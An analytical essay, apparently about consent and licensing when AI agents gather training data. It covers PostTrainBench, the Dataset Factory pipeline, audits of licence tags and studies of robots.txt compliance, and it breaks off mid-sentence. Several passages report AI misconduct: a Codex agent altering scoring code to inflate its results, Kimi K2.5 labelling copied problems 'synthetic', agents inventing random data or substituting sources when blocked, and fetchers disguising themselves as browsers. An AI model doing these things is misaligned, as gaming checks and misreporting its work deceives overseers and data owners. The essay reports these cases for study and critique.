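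The same study offers some evidence that a compulsory step changes an agent's behaviour more than advice does. Without guidance, a Claude agent based 57% of its attempts on concrete evidence, such as the results of earlier runs. This rose to 70% when the agent could consult summaries of research papers, and to 91% when it had to cite evidence before every change. A language model assigned these ratings, and the compulsory version differed from the others in several ways. It also produced slightly worse training sets. If the pattern holds for consent, an agent that has to record a data set's source and licence before downloading it would check them more reliably than one given a general reminder that licences matter.

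The program through which the agent downloads data could check for consent. For a web page, it would check the same things as a crawler that respects opt-outs. For a data set, it would read the licence and compare the listed sources with known refusals. If the terms were unclear, it could refuse the download, just as PostTrainBench's judge was instructed to disallow data of uncertain origin. This would in effect be an opt-in rule. Each time the program allowed or refused a download, it could also remind the agent of the rule and record the address, date and terms.

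This check would bind the agent only if the agent had no other way onto the internet. The agents in PostTrainBench had a command line and could have written their own download programs. They would also have to be unable to alter the check. In an early version of the experiment, Rank and colleagues found that an agent running in OpenAI's Codex software had altered the scoring code to inflate its results.

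A second check, just before training, could reject any example that did not match an entry in the download record. This would catch data that came in by another route, but it would also block examples the agent wrote itself, unless the operator exempted them. An agent could then get copied text through the check by claiming to have written it. Kimi K2.5 mislabelled data in this way when it called contaminated programming problems "synthetic".

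Post-run audits have become somewhat broader. *MMPostTrainBench* (2026), which extends the task to models that also handle media such as images, describes audits for unauthorised data access and use of forbidden parts of a data set, as well as contamination. A run that fails receives the base model's score. The audit has no category for licences or opt-outs, and the published audit covers only one of the three runs that each agent made on each benchmark.

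An auditor who did look for licence breaches would depend on the licence stated on the data set's page. If an uploader had wrongly declared a collection of photographs free to use, the download check, the training check and the audit would all let it through.

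## Dataset Factory: a system that finds, builds and publishes data sets without case-by-case approval

Over 81.53 hours in November 2026, a system called Dataset Factory built fourteen data sets from public sources and released them on GitHub and Hugging Face without anyone approving the individual releases. Eduardo Ariño de la Rubia and Szilard Pafka, who built the system for a small research group, describe it in *Operating an Agent-Driven Dataset Factory*.

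Each data set is a table of records with a yes-or-no question attached, such as whether a court case will go to trial within 36 months. Researchers use such tables to test statistical prediction methods. The publishers of public records probably object to reuse less often than photographers or newspapers do, so consent is less of a problem for Dataset Factory, but the same design could collect more contested material.

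### From a public source to a release

A conventional program, the controller, moves each candidate through the stages and calls a language model for particular tasks:

1. A model with web search looks for a source. It inspects the downloads, the definitions of the fields and the terms for redistribution, then proposes a prediction task or gives a reason for deferring.
2. The controller checks that the proposal has all its required fields and does not repeat an earlier task.
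3. In a second task, a model without web access writes the Python code that will build the data set.
4. A temporary server runs the code, checks the resulting files and trains a simple prediction model as a baseline.
5. A reviewing model compares the code with the description of the task and answers "accept", "repair" or "reject".
6. The controller publishes what the reviewer accepted and downloads both public copies to confirm that they match the approved version.

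All these tasks used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and each had to finish within ten minutes. In that time the discovery model had to find a source, understand its fields and read its terms. The models could not publish anything themselves, and the reviewer could not overrule a failed automatic check. The operators had set a policy in advance that allowed the release of any data set that passed every check. They fixed technical faults during the 81.53 hours, but the records show no manual change to which sources were chosen, how data sets were built or which ones were accepted.

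Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's description includes only one consent signal, the terms for redistribution. It doesn't mention robots.txt or reservations against AI training. A publisher could allow redistribution but reserve AI training in a separate file that the discovery model never opened. The controller's check of the proposal could detect an empty field but not a misread licence.

### Where candidates dropped out

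Fifty-four candidates got past discovery. When the observation period ended, they stood as follows:

| Outcome | Candidates | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 14 | Passed all checks |
| Deferred during building | 34 | Too many failed attempts |
| Deferred during building | 1 | The building model chose to defer |
| Deferred after review | 2 | Too many rounds of repair |
| Rejected by the reviewer | 2 | None given |
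| In progress | 1 | |

None of the 37 deferrals is labelled as a licence problem, but some builds may still have failed because a publisher restricted access. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka mention that the system can return to researching the same source after a failure over access or terms, but they do not count such cases.

Licence refusals are more likely to have happened earlier, before candidates joined the 54. The discovery model could defer at that stage and did so in 30 of its 185 attempts, but the published figures do not include its reasons. If most of the 30 deferrals concerned redistribution terms, the system was rejecting a fair number of sources because of their licences. If none did, either the sources had suitable terms or the model overlooked the unsuitable ones.

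The whole operation cost about $38, or $2.74 for each published data set. This figure includes failed attempts, model use, servers and hosting, but not developing the system or anyone's working time. A successful candidate typically took 109 minutes from admission to publication.

### A selection rule that the code contradicted

One of the fourteen data sets concerns a US programme, Small Business Innovation Research, in which government agencies fund small firms in phases. The task is to predict whether a firm's first Phase I award leads to a Phase II award from the same agency within four fiscal years. According to the published selection rule, "no outcome field is used to select rows", so what happened to a firm later should not affect whether it is in the table.

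The code broke this rule. For each firm, it searched the four years after the first award and dropped the firm if it found an award from the same agency with an unknown phase. Nobody could apply that filter when making a real prediction, because the later records would not exist yet. A prediction method's score on this table might therefore not hold for new firms. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did not measure the effect.

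The reviewing model had the complete code, a description of the population, the results of the automatic checks and an instruction to compare the code with the population rules. It did not have the full selection rule that the release would publish. Its response described the dropped records as "excluded rather than labeled negative" and stated that the population matched the rule. It accepted the data set without asking for a repair. In a separate review, Anthropic's model Fable later found the contradiction by comparing the published code with the published rule.

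The missing rule may explain only part of the failure. The reviewer had the code that dropped the firms and approved of it, and nobody knows whether the full rule would have changed its answer. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka propose giving the reviewer the complete rule and having it check every filter in the code against that rule, but they have not tested this. Using the data did not expose the fault either, since the agents that tried out the releases completed their prediction experiments on this one too.

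### How a licence review could fail in the same way

For licences, too, the reviewer received a compact report rather than the publisher's full terms. The report could omit a condition such as "some tables belong to third parties", just as the reviewer's material had omitted the selection rule. The reviewer could look up the publisher's pages, but would have little reason to if the report looked complete. It could also read a restriction and explain it away. "Free for research use", for example, is easily mistaken for permission to publish.

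A licence error would also be harder to discover later. Anyone can find the selection fault by comparing two published documents, but finding a licence fault requires checking the source's own terms. Prediction methods work equally well on data released without permission. The Fable reviews examined the meaning of the tasks, their timing and the selection of rows, but not licences, so nobody has measured whether Dataset Factory read its sources' licences correctly. Somebody still could, because the system keeps evidence of the terms and digital fingerprints of the source files.

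Tests of similar systems mostly measure the quality of the data. In 2025 Ma, Qian and colleagues presented the web collector *AutoData*, which is unrelated to the 2026 document filter of the same name. Their main results cover accuracy, completeness, time and cost, but include no measure for licences. DatasetResearch, a benchmark from the same year, tests how well agents find data sets that meet a stated need. In *AutoDataBench*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents write new training tasks and listed eight defects that reduce a task's score to zero. The list includes copying a task from the web but not breaching a licence.

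A more cautious design separates collection from the licence check. Graziani, Molnar and colleagues (2025), in *Making Sense of Data in the Wild*, used two agents to download records from Zenodo, a research repository. Each record was also checked offline to confirm that its licence allowed the intended use. Graziani and colleagues do not say whether people or software did this.

### How often licence tags are wrong

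Dataset Factory's discovery model could read terms on a publisher's own site. An agent that collects ready-made data sets, as in PostTrainBench, mostly has to rely on the licence tag, a short label that the uploader chooses.

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen et al., 2023), by the group of the same name that also produced *Consent in Crisis*, compared such tags with the creators' own terms for 1,858 fine-tuning text data sets from 44 popular collections. For each data set, annotators searched the paper, code repository and web pages for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. On Hugging Face, 69% of the data sets had no stated licence, but the annotators found one for more than two thirds of these. They judged 27% of Hugging Face's entries too permissive, including restricted data sets with no tag at all.

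An agent looking for commercially usable data needs to know how often a tag that allows commercial use is wrong. The counts in the audit give an answer. Of the 1,858 data sets, 462 had such a tag on Hugging Face:

| What the creators' terms allowed | Data sets | Share of the 462 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial use | 176 | 38% |
| No terms found | 164 | 35% |
| Non-commercial use only | 113 | 24% |
| Academic use only | 9 | 2% |

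About one in four of these tags were therefore attached to data whose creators had ruled out commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think uploaders often mistook the licence of the accompanying code for the licence of the data. The share depends partly on the audit's decision to count OpenAI's terms as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using text written by OpenAI's models to develop competing models, but they may not bind people who received the text from somebody else. Tags may also have improved since 2023.

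Creators who build a data set from other people's work can also choose a licence that they have no right to give. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Do Not Trust Licenses You See*, trained an agent called AutoCompliance at LG AI Research to look for such cases. It starts from a data set's web page, finds the licence terms and sources, and repeats the search for each source until it finds no more sources.

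To test it, legal experts agreed on the correct sources and licence terms for 216 popular data sets on Hugging Face. Kim and colleagues then scored each answer by its overlap with the experts' list:

accuracy = items in both lists ÷ items in either list

| | Sources | Licence terms | Time per data set | Cost per data set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCompliance | 81.0% | 95.8% | 53 seconds | $0.29 |
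| Lawyers | 64.2% | 87.7% | 40 minutes | $207 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25.0% | 39.8% | not given | not given |
| Perplexity Pro | 28.2% | 22.2% | not given | not given |

The two chatbots date from September 2024, and current models would probably do much better. But the test measures only whether an agent finds the right documents, and an agent could find the correct licence page and still misread it.

Kim and colleagues then ran AutoCompliance on 3,612 data sets and all the sources it could trace for them. They found 2,852 data sets whose own terms allowed commercial use. Once they took the sources into account, only 605 of these, or 21%, still had an acceptable risk rating.

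The rating explains part of this steep drop. LG scores each data set from 1 (high risk) to 5 (low risk) on criteria such as the right to modify the data, and combines the scores like this:

overall score = sum over all criteria of (weight × lowest score anywhere in the chain)

One risky source is therefore enough to lower the result, however little of the data came from it. UltraFeedback, a data set with a permissive MIT tag, rates as low risk on its own terms but as high risk once the rating includes Common Crawl and GPT-4, which helped to produce it. A court might see no problem with either source. Only 21% of the data sets would satisfy a cautious company, but the other 79% are not necessarily unlawful. According to LG AI Research's *About NEXUS*, licensed attorneys also check the tool's findings, but the company does not guarantee that the findings are accurate.

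Even a correctly tagged permissive data set can lack the text an agent needs to comply with its licence. Licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow copying on condition that the licence text and the copyright notice stay with the work. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for both in 1,015 permissively tagged data sets. The licence text was missing from 96.5%, and only 2.3% had both. An agent that republished one of the others would be missing at least one of the two, and its copy might fall outside the licence.

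### How a non-commercial condition gets lost

Licence restrictions are seldom kept when people build on one another's work. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains from a data set on Hugging Face through a model to an application on GitHub. Among chains with a stated licence at every step, permissive labels lasted to the end in 95.1% of cases, compared with fewer than 7% for each type of stricter licence. The terms of one data set, Wukong100m, forbid commercial use and adaptations, but none of the 89 models built on it carried the restriction.

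Part of the contrast may be accidental. Developers usually license software permissively, so one who never looked at the data's terms would still preserve a permissive label. The study tracks labels rather than breaches, and it covers only models that declare their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) looked for licence conflicts and found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application violate the model's licence.

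An invented example shows how a condition can disappear without anyone intending to remove it.

1. A museum publishes 2,000 photographs of birds under CC BY-NC, a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and forbids commercial use.
2. A student adds 8,000 pictures that are free of copyright, labels all 10,000 with the names of the birds and uploads the collection. She tags it CC BY, which allows commercial use, because she is thinking of her own labels. Her description credits the museum.
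3. An agent searches for pictures that allow commercial use. It finds the student's tag, copies 5,000 of the pictures at random and publishes them as a new data set, also under CC BY, with credit to the student.
4. A company downloads the agent's data set to train a model for a paid bird-watching app.

About 1,000 of the company's pictures come from the museum. The student could license only what was hers, so the non-commercial condition still applies to these pictures, but the company has no indication of this. The student's description contained a lead to the museum, and the agent was the last in the chain to have it. The agent credited only the student, which left everyone later in the chain without that lead. Under LG's scoring, the museum's low score for commercial use would carry over to both later data sets, but only if the tracing agent could find the museum.

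The company may not need the licence if its country's copyright law allows training without permission. The agent has a weaker position because it relied on the licence to publish copies of the photographs. If the student had recorded the source and licence of each picture, the agent could have left out the museum's and kept the rest. A single tag for a mixed collection does not show which pictures to leave out, so it is reliable only if it is as strict as the terms of the strictest source.

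Sometimes the first person in the chain had no rights to pass on. Jewitt and colleagues recount that Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated with a label saying it was MIT-licensed. The legal risk can be large. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US court ruled that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion.

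### Terms that wait for a click

Some publishers make users accept the terms before a download starts. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), who develop research agents for Earth-science archives, write in *From FAIR to AWARE* that where these archives require acceptance, users must click on a website for each data set. A fully autonomous retrieval therefore stops until a person acts. They do not count how often this happens.

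For a publisher, this stop has advantages over a tag because it comes before the download, presents the publisher's own wording, and ties the acceptance to someone who can be held responsible for it. But people often click without reading, and an agent with a browser, like those InSTA sent to live websites, might press the button itself unless its operator had forbidden it.

An agent might also try to get around the obstacle. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that one of their agents lost access to a climate simulation and substituted a different one. When downloads failed during development, agents filled in the missing variables with random numbers. Neither case involved a licence, but an agent that cannot get past an acceptance page could find a copy on a sharing site, where an uploader has replaced the terms with a tag. To prevent this, the operator would need to require the agent to refer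 blocked sources to a person instead of searching for substitutes.

The delay caused by human approval depends on the stage at which it is required. Dataset Factory moved a candidate past discovery about every 90 minutes, day and night. If each source had needed approval at that stage, someone would have had to be available around the clock, or the system would have been idle for much of the time. Approval just before publication would have required only about one decision every six hours, but by then the system would already have copied and processed the data, including data for many candidates that it never published.

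LG paid $207 per data set for its lawyers' work. At that rate, a thorough licence check that traced the sources of one release would cost about 75 times as much as Dataset Factory spent on producing the release. AutoCompliance, at $0.29, would add about a tenth to the production cost. Operators therefore have a strong incentive to automate the check and keep lawyers for the doubtful cases.

Kuznetsov and colleagues still want licence terms to be accepted, but would let a person delegate the acceptance. Publishers would state their terms in machine-readable form, and an agent could accept them on behalf of a named person or institution and record the acceptance. A university might authorise its agents to accept any licence that asks only for credit, and require a member of staff to decide on non-commercial or unclear terms. Dataset Factory's standing policy also replaces individual decisions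 with a general one, but delegated acceptance would give the publisher a named party who had agreed to its particular terms. The arrangement would protect the museum in the example only if the agent had to accept the museum's own terms rather than the student's version of them.

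## Whether automated fetchers obey robots.txt

If the agent had gone to the museum's own website instead of the student's copy, it could have checked a robots.txt file before taking any pictures. Whether a program checks this file depends largely on what kind of fetcher it is. Training crawlers visit under published names and follow links on their own schedule. Assistants' fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User, visit when a user asks a question. Some agents use an ordinary browser, and the site receives only the browser's name.

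Several large AI companies have promised that their training crawlers will obey robots.txt, and most of the crawlers that researchers could test did. The companies disagree about whether the fetchers that AI assistants use should obey it too. Compliance is hardest to check when requests identify themselves as coming from a browser, and a system that chooses its own training data can easily make such requests.

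### Training crawlers with published names

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up their own websites and recorded which of 24 AI user agents obeyed robots.txt. Three of the 24, including Google-Extended, are names that site owners can list in the file but that no crawler uses when it visits, and 13 others never visited. Seven of the remaining eight obeyed: GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Common Crawl's CCBot, Meta's Meta-ExternalAgent, Amazonbot, Applebot and ChatGPT-User. Bytespider, which collects training data for ByteDance, did not.

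The operators of six of the eight crawlers had publicly promised to respect robots.txt, and all six crawlers did so in these tests. Liu and colleagues found no such promise for Meta-ExternalAgent or Bytespider. Cui, Zha and colleagues also record in *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had committed by 2025 to having their bots respect the file. However, the tests covered only eight crawlers, and compliance on a small research site is weak evidence of how a crawler treats a large newspaper's site.

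In 2025 Kim, Bock and colleagues tried three versions of robots.txt and found that bots complied less as the rules became stricter. An owner who closes a whole site may therefore get less compliance than one who sets looser rules. Bots for search engine optimisation complied the most and search engines' crawlers were among those that complied the least, with AI assistants and AI data scrapers in between. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that some scrapers obey only some directives.

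Kim, Bock and colleagues traced some apparent violations of robots.txt to impostors using the names of bots that otherwise obey it. Any study that identifies visitors by the names they give can wrongly count an impostor's visits against a company. It can also miss visits by the company's own crawler if that crawler uses a browser's name.

Cui and colleagues looked for text from restricted sites in trained models. They tested 2,622 sentences from nine categories of website, and counted a sentence as memorised if a model could reproduce it almost word for word. Closed models had memorised 382 of the sentences and open ones 93. Models produced near-copies of sentences from some news sites that shut out AI companies' bots, such as al.com and pennlive.com.

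Cui and colleagues treat these cases as violations of robots.txt, but the model may have learned the sentence without any crawler disobeying the file. The sentence may have come from a copy on another site, from a crawl that took place before the owner objected, or from Common Crawl. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a robots.txt file had conflicting rules for an AI company's own bot and for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. They also found that FineWeb, a widely used training set built from Common Crawl, contains pages from sites that restrict AI training. The memorised sentences are therefore good evidence that refused text reaches models, but they provide little evidence of how it got there.

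### Artists who would like to refuse

A crawler can only obey a robots.txt rule if somebody has written one. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading an explanation, many said they would like to use it against AI crawlers, but most did not trust AI companies to respect it. Some could not have used it because their hosting service did not let them edit the file. To see how common this was, Liu and colleagues also examined the services behind more than 1,100 artists' websites.

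The artists' distrust looks somewhat excessive for the largest companies' training crawlers, but more justified for ByteDance and the many crawlers that never visited the test sites. Liu and colleagues also tested services that block crawlers at the network level. The services protected sites better than robots.txt did, but their lists of AI crawlers were incomplete, and the services could not stop AI training by Google, Meta or the data company Webz.io.

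### Fetchers that answer a question

In 2025, according to Cui and colleagues, OpenAI stated that both GPTBot and ChatGPT-User honoured robots.txt. By autumn 2026, it said instead that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) compared that later position with those of Anthropic and xAI, and with how the companies' fetchers behaved.

| Fetcher | What the company states | What researchers observed |
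|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | 2025: honours robots.txt. 2026: the rules "may not apply" | Obeyed (Liu and colleagues); opened forbidden pages (Cui and colleagues); did not request the file (Chen and colleagues) |
| Claude-User (Anthropic) | 2026: respects robots.txt, with no exception for users' requests | Requested the file before visiting (Chen and colleagues) |
| xAI's fetcher | 2026: documentation silent | Used browser names; no request for the file could be traced to it (Chen and colleagues) |
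| Perplexity-User | 2025: does not follow robots.txt | Excluded from the test (Cui and colleagues) |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | 2025: does not claim to respect robots.txt | Never visited (Liu and colleagues) |

Liu and Cui each presented results in October 2025, but their findings on ChatGPT-User conflict. Cui and colleagues first asked AI assistants about five websites that publish unique, constantly changing information and had closed themselves to ChatGPT-User and Perplexity's search crawler. Both bots obtained current content from the sites. On their own server, Cui and colleagues then saw ChatGPT-User open addresses that robots.txt disallowed. The fetcher may have changed between the tests, or it may have obeyed inconsistently.

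Chen and colleagues ran their tests between September and November 2026. They put pages on two websites of their own and sent questions about those pages through the APIs of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Every page contained a code that nobody could guess, so a correct answer proved that the service had read the page. Each address also included a tag for the service being tested, so the researchers could attribute a visit without relying on the name the visitor gave.

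Claude-User requested robots.txt within a second before its first page, then reused the rules. For 99.9% of its page requests, it had requested the file within the previous hour. ChatGPT-User never requested it. xAI's fetcher might have read the file unnoticed among other visitors with browser names, because Chen and colleagues could not attach a tag to the address of robots.txt.

Chen and colleagues' robots.txt file allowed every crawler on every page, so their experiment measured which fetchers read the file, not which would obey a ban. They nevertheless conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt. For OpenAI this is a reasonable inference, because a fetcher can hardly follow a file it has not read, although the company could in principle give it a copy collected by another of its crawlers. The experiment did not test whether Claude-User obeys a ban.

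The researchers tested a firmer refusal, in which the server answers a request with HTTP 403 ("Forbidden"). OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers each sent one request and stopped. xAI's sent between four and fourteen overlapping requests, but it also sent several for pages that loaded normally, so the repeated requests were probably not an attempt to get past the refusal.

TollBit, which brokers licences between publishers and AI developers, has reported that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed addresses, according to PPC Land. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about unlicensed access, and a fetcher that reaches a disallowed address breaks no promise if its operator never promised to obey robots.txt. PPC Land also reports that a site that blocks both OpenAI's search crawler and ChatGPT-User loses visibility in ChatGPT's search results, because OpenAI honours the block on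 its search crawler. OpenAI says the block on ChatGPT-User may not apply to visits triggered by users.

### How refused pages still reach the answer

A fetcher can obey robots.txt while the assistant obtains the same page from another source. Seiden and colleagues tested this with 20 invented websites about fictitious people and companies. Each site gave every visiting program its own version of certain details, such as a person's home town. If a program calling itself Googlebot had received "New York" and a chatbot later answered "New York", the chatbot had probably obtained the page through Google. After waiting two months, the researchers questioned 22 chatbots and could trace details returned by 18 of them.

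Ten of the 18 gave details that the sites had shown only to the crawlers of the search engines Google, Bing or Brave. Claude's answers contained the version shown to Brave's crawler. A site owner who disallows Claude-User but allows Brave's crawler may therefore still find the site's content in Claude's answers, even though Claude-User obeys robots.txt. To prevent that, the owner would also have to remove the site from Brave's search engine.

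Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and added a robots.txt file barring all bots to the other ten. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning details from both groups over the next two weeks, while Duck.ai stopped for both. The other results do not prove that anyone violated robots.txt, since the search engines and chatbots already had copies when the ban appeared. Seiden and colleagues suggest future work that tests sites with the ban in place from the first day, which would distinguish disobedience from the use of old copies.

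### Requests under a browser's name

Six of the 18 chatbots returned details that the sites had shown to visitors that identified themselves as ordinary browsers. For Kimi, a chatbot from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the details matched eight different browsers and apps. Seiden and colleagues infer that its fetcher rotates through a long list of names, possibly to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues observed similar behaviour from xAI's fetcher, which presented itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. It typically sent six requests per question, and its requests overall came from addresses in more than a thousand networks. In a sample of 100 requests, only 38 came from hosting companies, where website operators expect to find bots. The fetcher did not otherwise behave like a browser, and there was no sign that it ran the pages' scripts. In August 2025, the network company Cloudflare reported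 that Perplexity had fetched pages from sites that disallowed it, using undeclared user agents.

In these cases, a company's fetcher identified itself as a browser. An agent that operates a real browser, as InSTA's did, produces the same entry in a server log. None of these studies measured whether such agents check robots.txt, but the agents probably do not unless a developer has added that step, because browsers do not request the file on their own. The companies' promises about named bots do not cover such visits.

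### Does an agent count as a user?

The dispute about the last two kinds of fetcher is about what counts as a "robot", a word the engineers of the 1990s had little reason to define. Luo lists "What is a 'robot'?" among the points where robots.txt fails in the slides for *Somesite I Used to Crawl*.

OpenAI argues that a person starts each ChatGPT-User visit and that the fetcher does not crawl automatically. There is a good case for this. People have always been free to read a public page without consulting robots.txt, and many use software that changes the page first, such as a screen reader that turns text into speech for a blind visitor or a tool that translates it. If robots.txt applied to everything that processes a page for a reader, a site could block people who use screen readers while admitting other readers. An assistant that fetches one page and summarises it for the person who asked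 is not obviously different.

Server load also supports this side. Robots.txt was originally created to prevent overload, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers typically sent one request per question. This puts no more load on the server than a human visitor would, and usually less, because a browser also loads images and scripts.

Publishers can answer that a fetcher stops resembling a browser once the page has arrived. Chen and colleagues observe that the fetcher hands the page to software instead of showing it to the user, which arguably brings it under robots.txt. They also found that once one account's question had caused OpenAI's, Anthropic's or xAI's service to fetch a page, the service used the stored copy to answer a different account's question in every completed trial. A reader's browser does not share its stored pages with strangers. The services also largely ignored the instructions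 with which a site can limit the storage of its pages, including "no-store". Browsers follow these instructions, and a company that claims the same freedom as a browser could fairly be expected to follow them too.

The number of such visits is also growing much faster than a person's reading could. Chen and colleagues cite Cloudflare data showing that fetches triggered by questions to AI assistants grew more than fifteenfold on its network during 2025. A human visitor may also see the advertisements, subscribe or come back, but few people who get an AI answer visit its sources. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a consent protocol for agents, cites a Pew Research Center study in which users shown a Google AI summary clicked on a source in it in only 1% of visits.

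A fetcher is comparable to a human reader when it opens a page for one person, answers the question and discards the text. The comparison is weaker when the company keeps the page for other customers, and weaker still if the page goes into a training set. OpenAI's reason for the exemption concerns only how the visit starts, while most owners who object care about what happens to the copy afterwards. A rule based on whether the company keeps the page would suit both sides better than one based on who started the visit, but website owners cannot check this and would have to trust the company's account.

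### What this means for an agent collecting training data

The argument that a fetcher acts for a user is hard to sustain when the system selects its own data. If an agent in PostTrainBench had opened a page every 30 seconds, it would have visited 1,200 pages in its ten hours. A person started the run, but nobody asked for any of the pages or would read them. This is closer to crawling than to a user's visit, even if the agent uses a tool made for such visits.

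The name that the site sees depends on the tool:

| How the agent fetches a page | Name in the server log | Who decides whether to check robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| The AI company's own web tool | ChatGPT-User, Claude-User or, with xAI, a browser | The AI company |
| A browser | The browser's ordinary name | The developer of the agent software |
| A download program that the agent writes | Whatever name the program sends | The agent, unless the operator requires a check |

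None of these visits would use the name GPTBot or ClaudeBot, the names an owner is most likely to have blocked to refuse training. Claude-User would obey a rule that named it, if Anthropic's statement holds. But an owner could not use robots.txt to let Claude answer questions about her work while keeping that work out of a training set, because Claude-User might be visiting for either purpose.

Responsibility is also harder to assign for an agent's downloads than for a crawler's. The AI company configures its web tool without knowing which customers will use it to build training sets. The customer knows the purpose but may never have checked how the tool treats robots.txt. The agent can also switch to its own downloader after the approved tool refuses a page, perhaps without intending to evade the refusal.

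Pages that assistants fetch can end up in training data even when nobody plans it. Liu and colleagues report that OpenAI says it does not directly use such pages for training, but they point out that the text could still get in if the company trains on users' conversations. In a data-selecting system, the agent can save the page directly as a training example. OpenAI's statement about its own training does not cover what a customer does with the text.

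Stored copies can delay the effect of an opt-out. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Anthropic and xAI could go on answering from an old copy for a day or more, and OpenAI for about half an hour. Suppose the photographer with the portfolio site uses robots.txt to block every bot at noon on Monday, and a customer of Anthropic's tool had opened one of her pages at 11 a.m. An agent that asks the tool for the same page that afternoon might receive the stored copy without any new request to her server, and other customers might still receive it on Tuesday. Chen and colleagues never changed their own robots.txt to a refusal, so it is unknown whether Claude-User would check her new file before using the copy.

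The photographer could not find out from her log, which records only that a program requested a page and, at best, which program it was. A visit for an answer and a visit for a training set look identical from the server. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (2026) points out the same limitation in earlier compliance studies, which measure whether bots fetch pages or have permission to, "not what a fetch leads to".

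The agent's operator is in a better position because it can see when the agent starts using a page for a different purpose. The operator could require the agent to check robots.txt before opening a page and again before saving it for training. In the second check, the agent would look up the rules for well-known training crawlers as well as the rules for the agent itself. The photographer's earlier robots.txt file closed the portfolio only to GPTBot and CCBot, so the agent could open a photograph to answer a question about it but would have to leave the photograph out of the training set.

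## Shoptet's default setting: who actually sets the opt-out

The photographer wrote her own robots.txt file, so an agent that reads it learns what she wants. Most owners of small online shops never write one, because the platform that hosts the shop generates it for them. In late summer 2026 Shoptet, a Czech platform of this kind, began adding a line to its customers' files:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
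```

A Content Signal states how content may be used after a crawler has fetched it. The signal here allows use for search but not for AI training, and it doesn't block crawlers from any page. Shoptet hosts about 40% of Czech online sales, according to *Aby AI nevypadala jako AI. Podnikatelé se učí dávat e-shopům „duši“* (Hesová, 2026), a sponsored article about the company. About 3,000 shops use its AI writing tools, which Hesová puts at less than a tenth of the total, so the platform must have more than 30,000 shops.

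*Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) uses Common Crawl's archived copies to date the change. Of the 25 shops sampled, 23 gained the line between mid-August and mid-September. Shoptet's help pages describe separate settings for search, AI answers and AI training, and an owner can allow, disallow or leave unset each one. By default, the platform allows search, disallows training and leaves AI answers unset. A trial shop opened in November had the same values preselected.

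The line now appears on 60.3% of Czech Shoptet shops. About 1% have a line that permits every use, and the others have no Content Signal. The files don't record why, but some owners may have cleared the setting, or Shoptet may not have applied the default to every existing shop.

Lawenda calls such a signal delegated consent. A platform or another intermediary sets it on behalf of its users, and it stays in place until they change it.

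### Tracing 45,837 opt-outs to the people who set them

In October, Lawenda visited every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain that Common Crawl had recorded from July to September 2026, plus some Polish domains from older records. Of these, 3,445,751 responded. He counted a site as opting out if it blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, refused training in a Content Signal or page tag, had a TDM reservation, or objected in plain language in robots.txt or a similar file. He did not count rules against all crawlers, because they do not mention AI.

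Lawenda then compared each robots.txt file with the templates of known vendors, the companies that supply shop platforms, hosting or network services. He could recognise a Shoptet file by its cart and product filter paths, even without the opt-out line, so he could also count the Shoptet shops that lacked that line. He separated opt-outs that a vendor writes by default from those the owner has to switch on. If a file matched no template but was identical on several sites, he assumed it came from a plugin or a copied list. He classed the rest as individual files.

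In total, 45,837 sites opted out. The opt-out rate ranged from 0.70% of sites on the German list to 3.82% on the Czech list. Vendor defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Assuming Shoptet's shops would not otherwise have opted out, removing its template would lower the Czech rate from 3.82% to 0.84% and the Slovak rate from 2.94% to 0.88%.

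| Vendor | How the opt-out gets into the file | Share of the vendor's sites that have it |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, Polish shop platform | Present unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, in its three main countries | Present unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% to 67.0% |
| Cloudflare, network company | Customer switches on a managed robots.txt | 0.32% to 2.09% |
| Squarespace, website builder | Owner switches on a setting | 0.19% |

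The vendors have different customers, so comparing them in the table does not isolate the effect of the default. Shoptet's history is better evidence that the default matters, since most of the sampled shops acquired the line within a few weeks of each other. So many owners are unlikely to have made the same decision independently.

Even among the individual files, Lawenda's labelling attributed 43% to software rather than to site owners. The classification seems sound. A language model labelled 300 sites without seeing his results and agreed with him on 299 of them about whether there was an opt-out. A separate check of 100 sites he had counted as having no opt-out found one he had missed. Because that sample was so small, he cannot rule out having missed up to a quarter of all opt-outs.

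Other vendors are making similar choices. Maho, which makes shop software, warns in its documentation that upgrading to version 26.9 adds a Content Signal with "ai-train=no" to the store's robots.txt. A merchant who installs the update has refused AI training, perhaps without noticing.

### How a refusal drops off Common Crawl's list

Lawenda's lists of domains came from Common Crawl, whose crawler many sites refuse. To see what the lists left out, he drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry, which publishes every registered address ending in .sk. Of the 7,787 that responded, 335 (4.30%) opted out. An estimate based on the Slovak list's rate of 2.94% would give only 229, missing 106 opt-outs, or about a third.

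This happens in five steps:

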